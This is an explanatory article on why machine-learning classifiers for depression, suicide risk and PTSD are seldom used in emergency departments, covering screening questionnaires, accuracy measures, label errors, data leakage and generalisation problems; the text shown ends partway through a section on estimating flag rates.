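# Why depression and distress classifiers are rarely used in emergency care

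## Emergency departments, patients in distress, and the models built to find them

An emergency department (ED), called A and E in the UK, is the hospital unit that receives patients who arrive without an appointment. Some come because they have hurt themselves or are afraid that they will. Others come with chest pain or a bad back but are also depressed or thinking about suicide, and go home without anyone finding out. Researchers have spent about twenty years building software to find these patients. A *distress classifier* labels a person's present state, such as depressed or not depressed, from speech, text, video or medical records. A *risk model* estimates the chance of a later event, such as a suicide attempt within 30 days. Researchers have published many models of both kinds, but almost none are in use in EDs.

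### From arrival to discharge

A 50-year-old woman might come to the emergency department on a weekday evening with abdominal pain, for the third time this year. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) divides such a visit into three phases: triage, diagnosis and disposition, which is the decision to admit a patient or send them home. Clinicians often have about four hours to complete all three.

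Triage is the first short assessment. In most EDs a nurse does it alone, following a protocol, and assigns the patient one of five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. The Emergency Severity Index, a scale common in the United States, is based on the resources a patient will probably need, while the Australasian Triage Scale is based on the longest acceptable wait for a doctor. The woman is in pain but stable, so she would probably be given a middle level. Neither scale will reveal a suicidal thought that she doesn't mention.

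This is the first point where a model could help. A risk model that uses medical records can run as soon as the desk has identified her, and a high score could prompt the nurse to ask about suicide. But beyond those records, a model has little to use at this stage except a chief complaint, vital signs and a few lines of notes. Srirag and colleagues point out that researchers usually test triage models on notes or records that already contain information from later in the visit, which makes the models look more accurate than they would be at the front desk.

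The patient then has blood tests, perhaps a scan, and a lot of waiting. If someone learns that she is suicidal, the department calls a psychiatric team or another mental health clinician. The wait for that consultation is the second point at which a classifier could be used, and it leaves time for a longer conversation. *Integration and Validation of a Natural Language Processing Machine Learning Suicide Risk* (Cohen, Wright-Berryman and colleagues, 2022) tested a language model of this kind in two EDs in the southeastern United States. The research team included staff of the model's developer, Clarigent Health. Mental health clinicians recorded interviews with suicidal patients about hope, secrets, anger, fear and emotional pain, which took seven minutes on average. The clinicians liked the questions and said they learned more from them than from a standard scale. It is less clear what a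 score would add, since the staff already knew that these patients were suicidal. It would have to help with a finer decision, such as whom to see first or whom to admit.

The third point is discharge. The scan is clear, the woman is about to go home, and the useful question is now what may happen to her over the next few weeks. A model has more to go on than it had at triage, because the department now has notes from the whole visit, but staff can do fairly little with a flag. *A Review of Depression in the Emergency Department* (Edwards, 2023), a guide for emergency doctors, advises them to consider screening for depression in patients with unexplained physical complaints, such as repeated visits for abdominal pain. Edwards also notes that emergency doctors seldom start antidepressants, and that the most common kind generally takes two weeks to work. In practice, a flag for depression at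 discharge leads to a referral, while a flag for suicidal intent can change what staff do immediately.

### Three questionnaires

Staff already have a cheap way of finding out, which is to ask.

The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), is the shortest of the common screening questionnaires. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* lists its four yes-or-no items: a recent wish to die, a feeling of being better off dead, thoughts of suicide in the past week, and any past attempt. One yes makes the screen positive and prompts a further question about current suicidal thoughts. NIMH's *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) Toolkit* gives the time as 20 seconds, which covers only the questions. After a positive screen, a trained clinician makes a brief safety assessment and decides whether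 the patient needs a full evaluation. The toolkit also instructs staff to ask any visitors to leave the room before screening, which may well take longer than the screen itself in a crowded department.

The screening version of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) has six questions, which ask in turn about a wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts, method, intent, a worked-out plan and suicidal behaviour. Most patients are asked only three of them, because the nurse skips to the sixth question if the patient answers "no" to the second, on thoughts of killing oneself. The ED form of Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026) ties each answer to an action. Patients who report a wish to be dead, or thoughts without intent, get a mental health referral at discharge. If a patient reports intent, a plan, or suicidal behaviour within the past three months, the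 nurse notifies a doctor or the mental health team at once and starts safety precautions. Published timings are vague; *Identifying and Managing Suicidality in Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, for example, reports that both the C-SSRS and the ASQ take "only minutes".

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) screens for depression with nine items, one for each diagnostic symptom. Each item is scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27, and the usual cut-off is 10. Patients can fill it in themselves. If a nurse reads it out, it will take longer than the ASQ because it has more than twice as many items, each with four possible answers instead of yes or no.

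These times add up over a year. In *Time Cost of Standardized Nursing Screens in the Emergency Department*, Migdal, Harper and colleagues (2019) used a stopwatch to time triage nurses in a Georgia hospital as they asked five routine questions about topics such as vaccines and allergies. Each question took between 4.4 and 6.3 seconds. Over the hospital's 83,860 ED visits a year, the five took 591 hours of nursing time. The study did not time suicide questions, but at the same volume a 20-second ASQ for every patient would take about 466 hours, and each additional minute of questions would add nearly 1,400. Nurses under pressure also skip questions. The Georgia nurses asked about recent travel in only 73 of 200 triages, although the question was on their form.

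Part of the case for using a model at triage is that it could save time, because nurses would only need to question the patients it picked out. This argument is weakest when the alternative is the ASQ, which already takes very little time.

### Patients nobody asks

The interest in EDs comes from two sets of figures. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, 2026) collected them for CARES, a Catalan project to design a suicide risk alert for EDs. In the studies it cites, between 38.8% and 59.9% of people who died by suicide had visited an ED in the preceding months or year and had not been screened for suicide risk there. When asked, between 4.6% and 11.6% of adults who had come for non-psychiatric reasons reported suicidal thoughts. In paediatric EDs, the range was 3.6% to 5.7%.

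Both ranges are rough. The first mixes look-back periods and populations, and one of its studies covers only mental health patients. One of the three papers behind the adult range describes a paediatric screening programme. Still, the general picture fits what clinicians report. Lisa Horowitz, one of the ASQ's developers, explains in NIMH's *Intramural researchers develop suicide risk screening toolkit for medical settings* that most such patients arrive with a physical complaint and will probably not mention suicide unless asked directly.

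The first range also covers only people who died by suicide. A large share of them pass through an ED, but they are a tiny share of the people an ED sees. *Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021) followed 92,643 adult ED patients, of whom eleven died by suicide within a month, or about one in 8,400.

### The models and what they need

Voice models work on the sound of speech. Depressed people tend to speak more slowly, with longer pauses, less energy and a flatter pitch (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026, *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*). Software measures features like these in a recording, and the model learns which combinations go with a clinician's assessment of depression. The model needs only a recording, but noise makes a clear one harder to get in an ED. Of the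 37 evaluations in that review, only three took place in an active clinical or community setting. The median number of participants was 118.

Language models, in the older and narrower sense of the term, analyse the words a patient says. The one that Cohen and colleagues tested counts words and phrases of up to three words in a transcript, then returns a probability that the speaker belongs with the suicidal patients whose interviews it was trained on. Interviewing the patient and producing the transcript take several minutes of somebody's time. Earlier work on the same training interviews had found that adding the sound of the voice did not improve the predictions. Other developers combine words and sound. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a depression model of this kind in a health insurance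 and care organisation, not in an ED.

Video analysis, the least developed of these approaches, requires a camera pointed at the patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Assessment using Audiovisual Cues* (2022) reviews this work. One study it cites, by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, was a proof of concept with psychiatric inpatients who were already acutely suicidal.

Risk models built on medical records need no input from the patient. The planned Catalan models use typical data from the previous 12 months: age, sex and income, earlier self-harm, psychiatric and physical diagnoses, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and use of health services. But these models can use only what somebody has coded, so they can't distinguish an ill person with no diagnosis on file from a person with no illness. Clinicians and patients who advised the Catalan team worried about this because people who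 are poor or homeless often have sparse records or none. The woman with abdominal pain has at least two earlier visits on file, so a records model would have some data for estimating her risk, though the estimate could be wrong.

Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, can process free text with little or no special training. They are much easier to try than the models described above, because a hospital can write an instruction instead of collecting hundreds of interviews. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, had such models sort 125 journal entries by the presence and severity of suicidal thoughts, but the entries were synthetic, so the test is weak evidence about real patients. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus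 human expert ratings*, compared models' suicide risk ratings with those of human experts. For adolescents, *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, a review from August 2026, finds the best evidence for flagging worrying text under human supervision, and much weaker evidence for letting a model handle a crisis by itself. ED researchers are testing the technology at scale, but not always to detect distress. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, studied general triage in 39,375 patients. Even a capable model can't detect distress from a triage note that reads only "abdominal pain, third visit", because the note contains no information about the patient's mood.

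### Counting right and wrong flags

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the software flags a patient. Cohen and colleagues tested their model on 37 suicidal patients and 33 others. With the threshold at a 20% probability, their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Suicidal (37) | Not suicidal (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 8 |
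| Not flagged | 10 | 25 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 27 of 37, or 73%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 25 of 33, or 76%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here 27 of 35, or 77%.

Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more suicidal patients. At 50%, the same model wrongly flags only two patients but misses 17 of the 37 who are suicidal. At 10%, it misses seven and wrongly flags 15. Which threshold is better depends on how serious it is to miss a patient compared with flagging one needlessly, and a hospital can't settle that with statistics.

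The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarizes a model's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 37 suicidal patients with each of the 33 other patients gives 1,221 pairs, and the model's AUC of 0.81 means that the suicidal patient had the higher score in about 990 of them. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.91.

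Unlike the other measures, PPV depends on how common the condition is. More than half of Cohen and colleagues' participants were suicidal. If 80 of every 1,000 adults had suicidal thoughts, a rate within the range the Catalan team reports, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag 58 of the 80 and 223 of the other 920. The PPV would fall from 77% to about 21%.

### Present state, diagnosis and future behaviour

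Whether a patient is suicidal now, whether she has a depressive disorder, and whether she will try to kill herself next month are different questions. A tool can be good at one and poor at another, but developers and clinicians often confuse them.

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* reports that the ASQ detects current suicidal thoughts in young patients with a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.6%, measured against a longer questionnaire on suicidal ideation. The paper gives lower sensitivities for predicting a later return to the ED for a suicide-related event, 77% in one study and 67% in another. For adult medical patients, *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* cites a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 89%, again for current risk.

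The C-SSRS screener is worse at predicting later suicidal behavior. Among the 92,643 patients in the 2021 study, it identified two of the eleven who died by suicide within 30 days, a sensitivity of 0.18. Its sensitivity for self-harm over the same period was 0.53. Eleven deaths are too few for a precise estimate, but a Stockholm study with more deaths also found limited accuracy. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, followed 18,684 patients from a psychiatric ED, 107 of whom died by suicide within a year. The AUC of the scale's questions on suicidal thoughts was 0.72 for suicide within a week, 0.69 within a month and 0.62 within a year, so a patient's answers seem to become less predictive fairly quickly.

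Some patients also conceal suicidal thoughts, and others have none on the day they are asked. *Utilizing digital predictive biomarkers to identify Veteran suicide risk* notes that many US veterans who died by suicide had answered "not at all" to the PHQ-9's item on suicidal thoughts. Bjureberg and colleagues report that guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, advise against using risk scales to predict suicide.

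According to Edwards's summary, a diagnosis of major depressive disorder requires at least two weeks of low mood or loss of pleasure, along with four or more other symptoms. The symptoms must impair the person's life, and neither drugs nor another illness can explain them. This is hard to establish during an ED visit, and emergency doctors seldom make the diagnosis. *Depressive State in the Emergency Department During COVID-19* reports that a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more has a sensitivity and a specificity of 88% for major depression. However, the score cannot rule out a thyroid problem or a week of heavy drinking as the cause of the symptoms. A voice model trained on PHQ-9 scores learns to predict questionnaire scores, not diagnoses, which is why Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded studies whose only labels were patients' own answers.

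Cohen and colleagues call the model they tested a suicide risk prediction model, but they scored it against the study group each patient had joined on arrival. One group had come in with suicidal thoughts or after an attempt, and the other had come in for something else. The test did not measure who went on to attempt suicide. The model is therefore a distress classifier in the terms used here, and its AUC of 0.81 for recognising how suicidal patients talk is not direct evidence of whether a doctor can safely send one of them home.

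### What a usable tool would have to do

Srirag and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on language processing for emergency care and found no report of clinical deployment in an ED workflow. This is partly because the models are weak, but a good model would face most of the same obstacles.

The model can help the woman with abdominal pain only if it remains accurate for patients who, like her, are tired and in pain and have incomplete records. It has to flag few enough people that staff can follow up each one, and it has to add something to what a nurse can learn by asking four questions in 20 seconds. The result has to arrive before the patient leaves, and a clinician has to see it and act on it. The hospital needs to know whether the law treats the software as a medical device. If it does, the developer needs authorisation for the hospital's planned use. Even if all of that works, someone still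 has to test the whole process in a working emergency department to find out whether patients benefit.

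## What a published accuracy figure measures

Papers on detecting depression from speech often report accuracies above 90%. Each figure applies to one model, one group of people and one definition of depression, and it can drop a long way when any of these changes. Before relying on it, a hospital should check how the researchers decided who was depressed, who took part, whether the model had information it wouldn't have in an emergency department, and how the model performed on people from elsewhere.

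### The interviews behind many of the scores

Many of these results come from one dataset, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), which contains interviews with 189 people recruited from US veterans and the general public around Los Angeles. As Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) describe in *DAIC-WOZ*, the interviewer was Ellie, an animated character on a screen. A person in another room operated Ellie, choosing from 191 fixed prompts that ranged from questions about sleep to "uh huh". Participants also completed the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts, and 56 of them scored in the depressed range. A later version, E-DAIC, has 275 participants and an Ellie that runs without an operator.

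*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review of language-based depression detection in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from the DAIC-WOZ interviews or a dataset derived from them. A flaw in these interviews therefore affects much of the field.

Papers that use them usually report an F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity:

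F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Researchers often calculate it once for the depressed group and once for everyone else, then average the two to get the *macro-F1*. Ishikawa and Duke's best model had a macro-F1 of 0.723 on E-DAIC, which they believe is the highest reported under equally strict testing. The model identified 54 of the 86 depressed participants, missed 32, and wrongly flagged 34 of the other 189.

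### Who counts as a case

A model's accuracy is its agreement with a label. The label can be a patient's own answers, a clinician's structured interview or a code in the medical record, and these sources differ a good deal in quality.

The DAIC-WOZ label is a questionnaire score. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) treats it as one and describes the task as screening. But *DepFlow* (2026), which uses the same data, calls 56 participants "clinically diagnosed with depression". A reader of *DepFlow* could easily conclude that its model matches psychiatrists' diagnoses, when it matches only questionnaire scores. *Audio Frequency-Time Dual Domain Evaluation on Depression Diagnosis* (2025) criticises the label itself, arguing that a single scale is not rigorous enough to classify people as depressed or not depressed.

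Some of the labels are also wrong. *DepFlow* changes one training label from "not depressed" to "depressed", following a correction that other researchers published in 2021. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) corrects several E-DAIC labels that contradicted the participants' own questionnaire scores. In a dataset this small, a few such errors can change which model appears to be best.

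Relying on self-report also makes it hard to tell whether a model outperforms clinicians. Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, tested 11 large language models on spoken accounts from 1,437 people. The models estimated the severity of each person's post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and the researchers compared the estimates with the person's own score on a symptom checklist. The best single models reached a correlation of about 0.48, so their estimates account for a little under a quarter of the variation in the scores. Two experts also rated 187 of the interviews, and the best models agreed with the self-reported scores more closely than the experts did. The models may have been better judges of PTSD, or the experts may have been judging something that the checklist doesn't capture. A comparison with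 the checklist can't distinguish the two.

Risk models built on medical records usually use diagnosis codes as labels, but these codes miss many cases. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (2026) estimates how many, using the records of 1,329,120 US veterans. Only 1.85% had a diagnosis code for self-harm at any time over about 20 years. The researchers trained a model to recognise veterans whose records resembled those of the coded group. To check it, they read the charts of 97 veterans without a code, chosen so that the model's probabilities for them were spread evenly from 1% to 97%. The notes in 39 of these charts described self-harm. After adjusting the model to match the chart review, the researchers estimated that codes captured 23.4% of the veterans with self-harm documented anywhere in their records (95% confidence interval 17.8% to 31.5%).

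The estimate depends heavily on those 97 charts and on a model that was only moderately good at picking out the right ones (AUC 0.68). The share may also differ elsewhere, because the veterans' health service records suicidal behaviour on special note templates and has less financial reason to code thoroughly than a hospital that bills for each service. But even at the upper end of the interval, more than two-thirds of the cases are uncoded. If the central estimate is right, a dataset labelled by codes would label about 80,000 of these veterans as never having harmed themselves, and researchers would count a false alarm whenever a model correctly identified one of them.

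Diagnosis codes are missing more often for some groups of patients than for others, which makes the gaps more harmful. In *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026), trained annotators read the records of 3,828 mental health visits to emergency departments by children and adolescents, and psychiatrists settled the disagreements. They found that 1,760 of the visits involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A classifier that used only the diagnosis codes and the chief complaint identified these visits with an AUC of 0.865. The AUC was 0.902 for girls and 0.817 for boys. Among patients with an intellectual disability it was 0.568, not much better than chance, although that group was small. A model trained on the codes as labels would learn to overlook the same patients.

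A label from a structured clinical interview avoids most of these problems, but it requires a clinician's time for every participant, so studies that use one tend to be small.

### Who took part

The median voice-model evaluation included 118 people (see the previous section), but accuracy is often measured on fewer because researchers set aside only part of the data for testing. In DAIC-WOZ, most papers have compared models on the same 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. Detecting or missing one more of those 12 people changes the sensitivity by about eight percentage points.

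Ishikawa and Duke tested how reliably E-DAIC's official test group of 56 people ranks classifiers. They built 96 versions of a depression classifier and ranked them twice, once on the 219 people outside the test group and once on the test group. The version that ranked first on the 219 people ranked twentieth on the test group, and the version that ranked first on the test group had ranked forty-first on the 219. When they redrew the test group at random 4,000 times from its own members, its top version stayed first in only 32.3% of the draws. A lead of a point or two on this test is therefore very weak evidence that one classifier is better than another.

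Researchers who repeatedly use the same small group can also tune a model to it, often without meaning to. Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz (2025), in *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning*, point to an earlier DAIC-WOZ model that scored an F1 of 0.96 on the data its developers used to adjust it and 0.67 on the separate test group.

Weber and colleagues' model combines the sound of the voice, the transcript and a set of summary measurements, and has an AUC of 0.88. The paper gives the sample as 189, but the published percentages fit a test group of 46, in which the model found eight of the 14 depressed people and wrongly flagged three of the other 32. On its own, the voice part had an AUC of 0.42, which is below chance, and the other two parts had 0.60 and 0.57. Weak models can do better when combined, but this gain is surprisingly large. *Tri-Modal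 Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders* (Cenacchi, Richards and Cao, 2025) combined words, voice and facial movement on the same family of interviews, and its combined model only matched the best single source on accuracy. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their model on an independent group.

A classifier's accuracy depends on the comparison group. Telling people with diagnosed depression from healthy volunteers is easier than finding the depressed patients in a waiting room, because the diagnosed people and the volunteers differ in many other ways. For example, the diagnosed group may be taking antidepressants and will have had more practice at talking about their mood. ANDROIDS, an Italian dataset of 64 depressed people and 52 controls, reduces this problem by matching the groups on age, gender and education. DAIC-WOZ is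 more realistic in one respect, because its "not depressed" group includes anyone who scored below the cut-off, and some of them may have had other kinds of distress. Papers sometimes call this group healthy controls anyway.

Neither dataset reflects conditions in an ED. There, a classifier would have to distinguish a depressed patient from one who is not depressed when both have abdominal pain, have waited four hours and are speaking slowly. I expect the slow, flat speech that voice models use as a sign of depression to be common in both groups.

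Exclusions can also make a sample easier to classify. The paediatric study counted only visits that already had some sign of a mental health problem, such as a psychiatric complaint or diagnosis, so it would have left out a child who came in with a broken wrist and said nothing about wanting to die. The veterans in the self-harm study all had at least two years of records, which many ED patients don't have.

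### Information that will be missing in use

*Leakage* means that the test data contain information about the answer that the model will not have when a hospital uses it. A model with leakage can score very well and still be useless, and readers cannot detect the leakage from the score alone.

The best-known example involves the prompts given by Ellie, the interviewer in DAIC-WOZ. Several research groups had improved their results on the dataset by giving their models both sides of the conversation, reasoning that the questions provide context for the answers. Burdisso and colleagues tested this by training two kinds of model on the participants' words alone and then on Ellie's words alone. Both kinds identified depressed participants better from Ellie's words, with macro-F1 rising from 0.85 to 0.88 for one and from 0.72 to 0.84 for the other.

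This happens because the interview branches. About halfway through, Ellie asks about past mental health problems. If a participant mentions a diagnosis, the operator chooses follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". A model only has to detect those questions to classify the participant. When Burdisso and colleagues gave one model just the first half of Ellie's prompts, it scored 0.60. With just the second half it scored 0.84, the same as with the whole interview. They then exploited the flaw by flagging a participant only when the Ellie model and the participant model agreed. This scored 0.90, the highest text-only score on this dataset at the time.

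If an emergency department model identified suicidal patients based on whether the nurse had started asking about suicide, it would be accurate, but it would only identify patients the nurse already knew about.

Watawana and colleagues found the same problem in two more datasets. The effect was largest in ANDROIDS, where the interviewers were human and were told to say as little as possible. A model given only the interviewers' words scored 0.98, while the same kind of model given only the participants' words scored 0.79. The shortcut was less dependable on the separate DAIC-WOZ test group, where the better Ellie model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.62 and its participant-only counterpart's fell from 0.85 to 0.59. Some of the original scores therefore reflected tuning to 35 interviews as well as leakage from the prompts.

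A model can also score well by recognising the speaker. Researchers often cut each interview into short segments to get more training examples. If they then divide the segments at random, the same person ends up in both the training and the test data. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect on DAIC-WOZ. They tested every model on the same 714 segments from 38 people and always trained on 5,117 segments, varying only whether 714 of the training segments came from those 38 people. One model classified 97.65% of the test segments correctly when its training data included those people and 58.74% when it didn't. Always answering "not depressed" would be correct for 70% of the people in DAIC-WOZ, so 58.74% may well be worse than using no model.

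The same model could identify the speaker of a segment 91% of the time, when chance was under 3%. Yeh and colleagues also tried a training method that penalises a model for learning who is speaking, but it raised accuracy on new speakers only to 62.36%. Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 studies in which at least six had the same participants in both the training and the test data, and another 16 gave too little detail to check. A reader should look for a statement that rules out this overlap. If the paper doesn't have one, a very high score is a reason for suspicion.

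A published accuracy figure can be wrong because of errors in the data file. While studying how the voice changes over a DAIC-WOZ interview, Samanta (2026), in *Entropy-Dominated Temporal Vocal Dynamics as Digital Biomarkers for Depression Detection*, found that a previously combined data file contained the same vocal trajectory for more than one participant. Such duplicates can put the same data in both the training and test sets, and can also attach one person's voice to another person's label. Samanta rebuilt the data from the raw recordings, so the published results do not contain the error. Those results are modest. Among 142 people, the best set of voice features had an AUC of 0.646, or 0.615 when the model's settings were chosen without using the people it was tested on. It found 17 of the 42 depressed participants and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 100.

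A classifier can also rely on legitimate information that is available in the test but missing in practice. Ishikawa and Duke compared passages in which each E-DAIC participant talked about symptoms of depression with passages in which the same person said little about them. The text model's probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average for the symptom passages, while the audio model's hardly changed. It is reasonable for a model to respond to talk of hopelessness or lost sleep, but the DAIC-WOZ interviews were designed to bring these subjects up, and the woman with abdominal pain will mostly talk about her pain.

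The paediatric study has a similar limit. Its best classifier reached an AUC of 0.977 by adding clinical notes and all the other recorded data to the codes, including whether the hospital admitted the child. Using these data was reasonable because the study aimed to count past visits, but a triage nurse has none of them.

The table collects recent results on the DAIC interviews from tests that kept training and test participants apart.

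| Study | Input | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samanta | Voice | 142, in rotation | AUC 0.615 |
| Yeh and colleagues, best model | Voice | 38 | 70.3% of segments correct |
| Watawana and colleagues, best model | Participant's words | 47 | Macro-F1 0.68 |
| Ishikawa and Duke | Words, plus a language model's rating | 275, in rotation | Macro-F1 0.723, AUC 0.768 |
| Weber and colleagues | Voice, words and summary features | About 46 | Macro-F1 0.75, AUC 0.88 |

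The measures differ, so the rows are not a ranking. None of the figures is close to the accuracies above 90% that are common in this literature, and the highest comes from one of the smallest test groups.

### Other hospitals, languages and groups

A model can pass all of these checks and still perform poorly on people from another dataset. Ishikawa and Duke took two public classifiers that had scored about 0.95 on participants from their own datasets who were not in the training data, and applied them unchanged to other datasets. The first classifies transcripts of Chinese interviews. Its AUC was 0.98 on its own dataset, 0.67 on a second Chinese dataset of 36 people, and between 0.42 and 0.56 on a third dataset of 62 people, depending on how severe symptoms had to be to count as depression.

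The macro-F1 scores fell even further, to 0.238 on the English interviews of E-DAIC. A model that labelled all 275 participants as depressed would get the same score. A hospital can fix part of such a failure by using data from its own patients to choose a new threshold, but this won't improve a low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Language explains some of this. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) reviews evidence that slower speech accompanies more severe depression in English, Spanish and Dutch, but that voice models don't work well between languages like English and tonal languages like Mandarin. Pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin, so speakers have less freedom to let it go flat. The second classifier that Ishikawa and Duke tested, which was trained on the Italian ANDROIDS interviews, doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Its audio part had an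 AUC of 0.77 on one Chinese dataset, 0.48 on another and 0.52 in English. The recording equipment, interview questions and definition of depression also differed between datasets, and any of these could have mattered as much as the language.

Some models still perform well on new groups of patients. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) tested speech models on people with multiple sclerosis, in a different language from the training data, and found that performance fell only modestly with acoustic features. This is encouraging for EDs, where most patients have some other illness. *Replicability and Validity of a New Artificial-Intelligence Assessment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2026) reports that, in a preregistered analysis, a language model for PTSD remained accurate on newly collected clinical data. Higher scores were also associated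 with higher spending on mental health care, a measure that doesn't rely on questionnaires.

Risk models have the same problem in new settings. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues tested their Vanderbilt University model in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (2021). The model performed unequally across clinical settings, and they advised recalibrating it before using it in a new one.

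A model with a high overall figure can also perform badly for some groups. In the paediatric study, the classifier that used codes and chief complaints had an AUC of 0.865 overall, but 0.754 for Black boys aged 6 to 12 and 0.684 for Hispanic boys of the same age. Adding the notes and the other data raised both groups' AUCs to about 0.96. This suggests that the gap came mainly from what staff had entered in the coded fields, and that better data could close it.

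Studies often include too few patients from a racial or ethnic group to show how accurate a model is for that group. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* found differences in the accuracy of suicide risk models across racial and ethnic groups, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped and some were very wide. For other groups there is no figure. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, which tested existing models in a mostly American Indian population, notes that the original validation of the Vanderbilt model reported no American Indian or Alaska Native patients among its 77,973. For another of the models, such patients accounted for 1.1% of visits. A hospital that serves an American Indian or Alaska Native community would have to measure the accuracy itself.

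### PREVIA: a model tested on emergency patients

PREVIA, published in *Nature Communications* in November 2026, comes closer to emergency care than anything in the table. It combines several large language models to predict which injured patients will later develop PTSD from their answer to an ordinary question such as "What brought you to the ED?" Psychiatric News' *Predicting PTSD in the ED Using Patient Narratives* (2026) summarises the results. The researchers recorded the accounts of 145 patients at two New York City trauma centres within 24 hours of injury. A month later, clinicians assessed them with the Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale, a structured interview.

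By then 43 patients had PTSD, and PREVIA had flagged 41 of them. Its precision was about 50%, so it must also have flagged about 41 patients who did not have PTSD. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | PTSD at one month (43) | No PTSD (102) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | about 41 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 61 |

Psychiatric News gives the overall accuracy as 78.5%, without defining it. The figure is probably *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here these are 95% and about 60%, which average to 78%, and a couple fewer false flags would account for the difference. It could also be an AUC of 0.785. Either would be sensible to report, but neither is the share of patients whom PREVIA classified correctly, which is 102 of 145, or 70%. Even that share can reveal little, since a rule that flagged nobody would also be right about 102 of the 145 while missing every case.

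PREVIA does well on the first check. Its label comes from a clinician's interview, and the prediction was made a month before the outcome, so the model could not have picked up the answer from the clinician's questions. The label also accounts for some of the apparent errors. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to include patients with milder symptoms, there were 58 cases, and PREVIA found 52. If it flagged the same people both times, about 11 of its 41 false flags were patients who had symptoms, but not enough for the diagnosis.

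The sample is a bigger concern. With 43 cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 85% to 99%. The study excluded severely injured patients who could not give consent, and they may have the highest risk of PTSD. It covers only trauma patients, 30% of whom developed PTSD, and precision would be lower in a group where fewer did.

The paper's title claims "expert-level accuracy", which refers to a comparison on 30 patients chosen at random from the 145. An experienced ED clinician evaluated the same accounts as PREVIA, with comparable accuracy. With so few patients, an accuracy of around 75% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the comparison could miss a considerable difference between the two. The clinician also judged recorded accounts, whereas in practice they could have seen the patient and asked questions.

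It is still unclear whether PREVIA would work at other hospitals. *A validated predictive algorithm of post-traumatic stress course following emergency department admission* (Schultebraucks, Shalev and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier PTSD model by PREVIA's senior author, Katharina Schultebraucks, and colleagues, which was developed and tested with ED patients from two independent sites. PREVIA depends on how people tell a story, which could vary more between places and languages than the contents of a medical record. Even at the two New York centres, finding 41 of the 43 patients meant flagging about 82 of the 145 people in the study, more than half.

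## How many patients a model would flag, compared with asking everyone

PTSD was common among the patients on whom PREVIA was tested. A smaller share of ED patients have suicidal thoughts, and a far smaller share attempt suicide in the following month, so a model for either outcome with the same sensitivity and specificity as PREVIA would have a lower positive predictive value (PPV). A hospital can estimate how much lower before installing one.

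### Flags in a department with 200 arrivals a day

The estimate needs the model's sensitivity, its specificity and the *prevalence*, which is the share of patients who have the condition. Multiplying the patients who have it by the sensitivity gives the true flags. Multiplying the patients who don't have it by (1 − specificity) gives the false flags. PPV is the true flags divided by all flags:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

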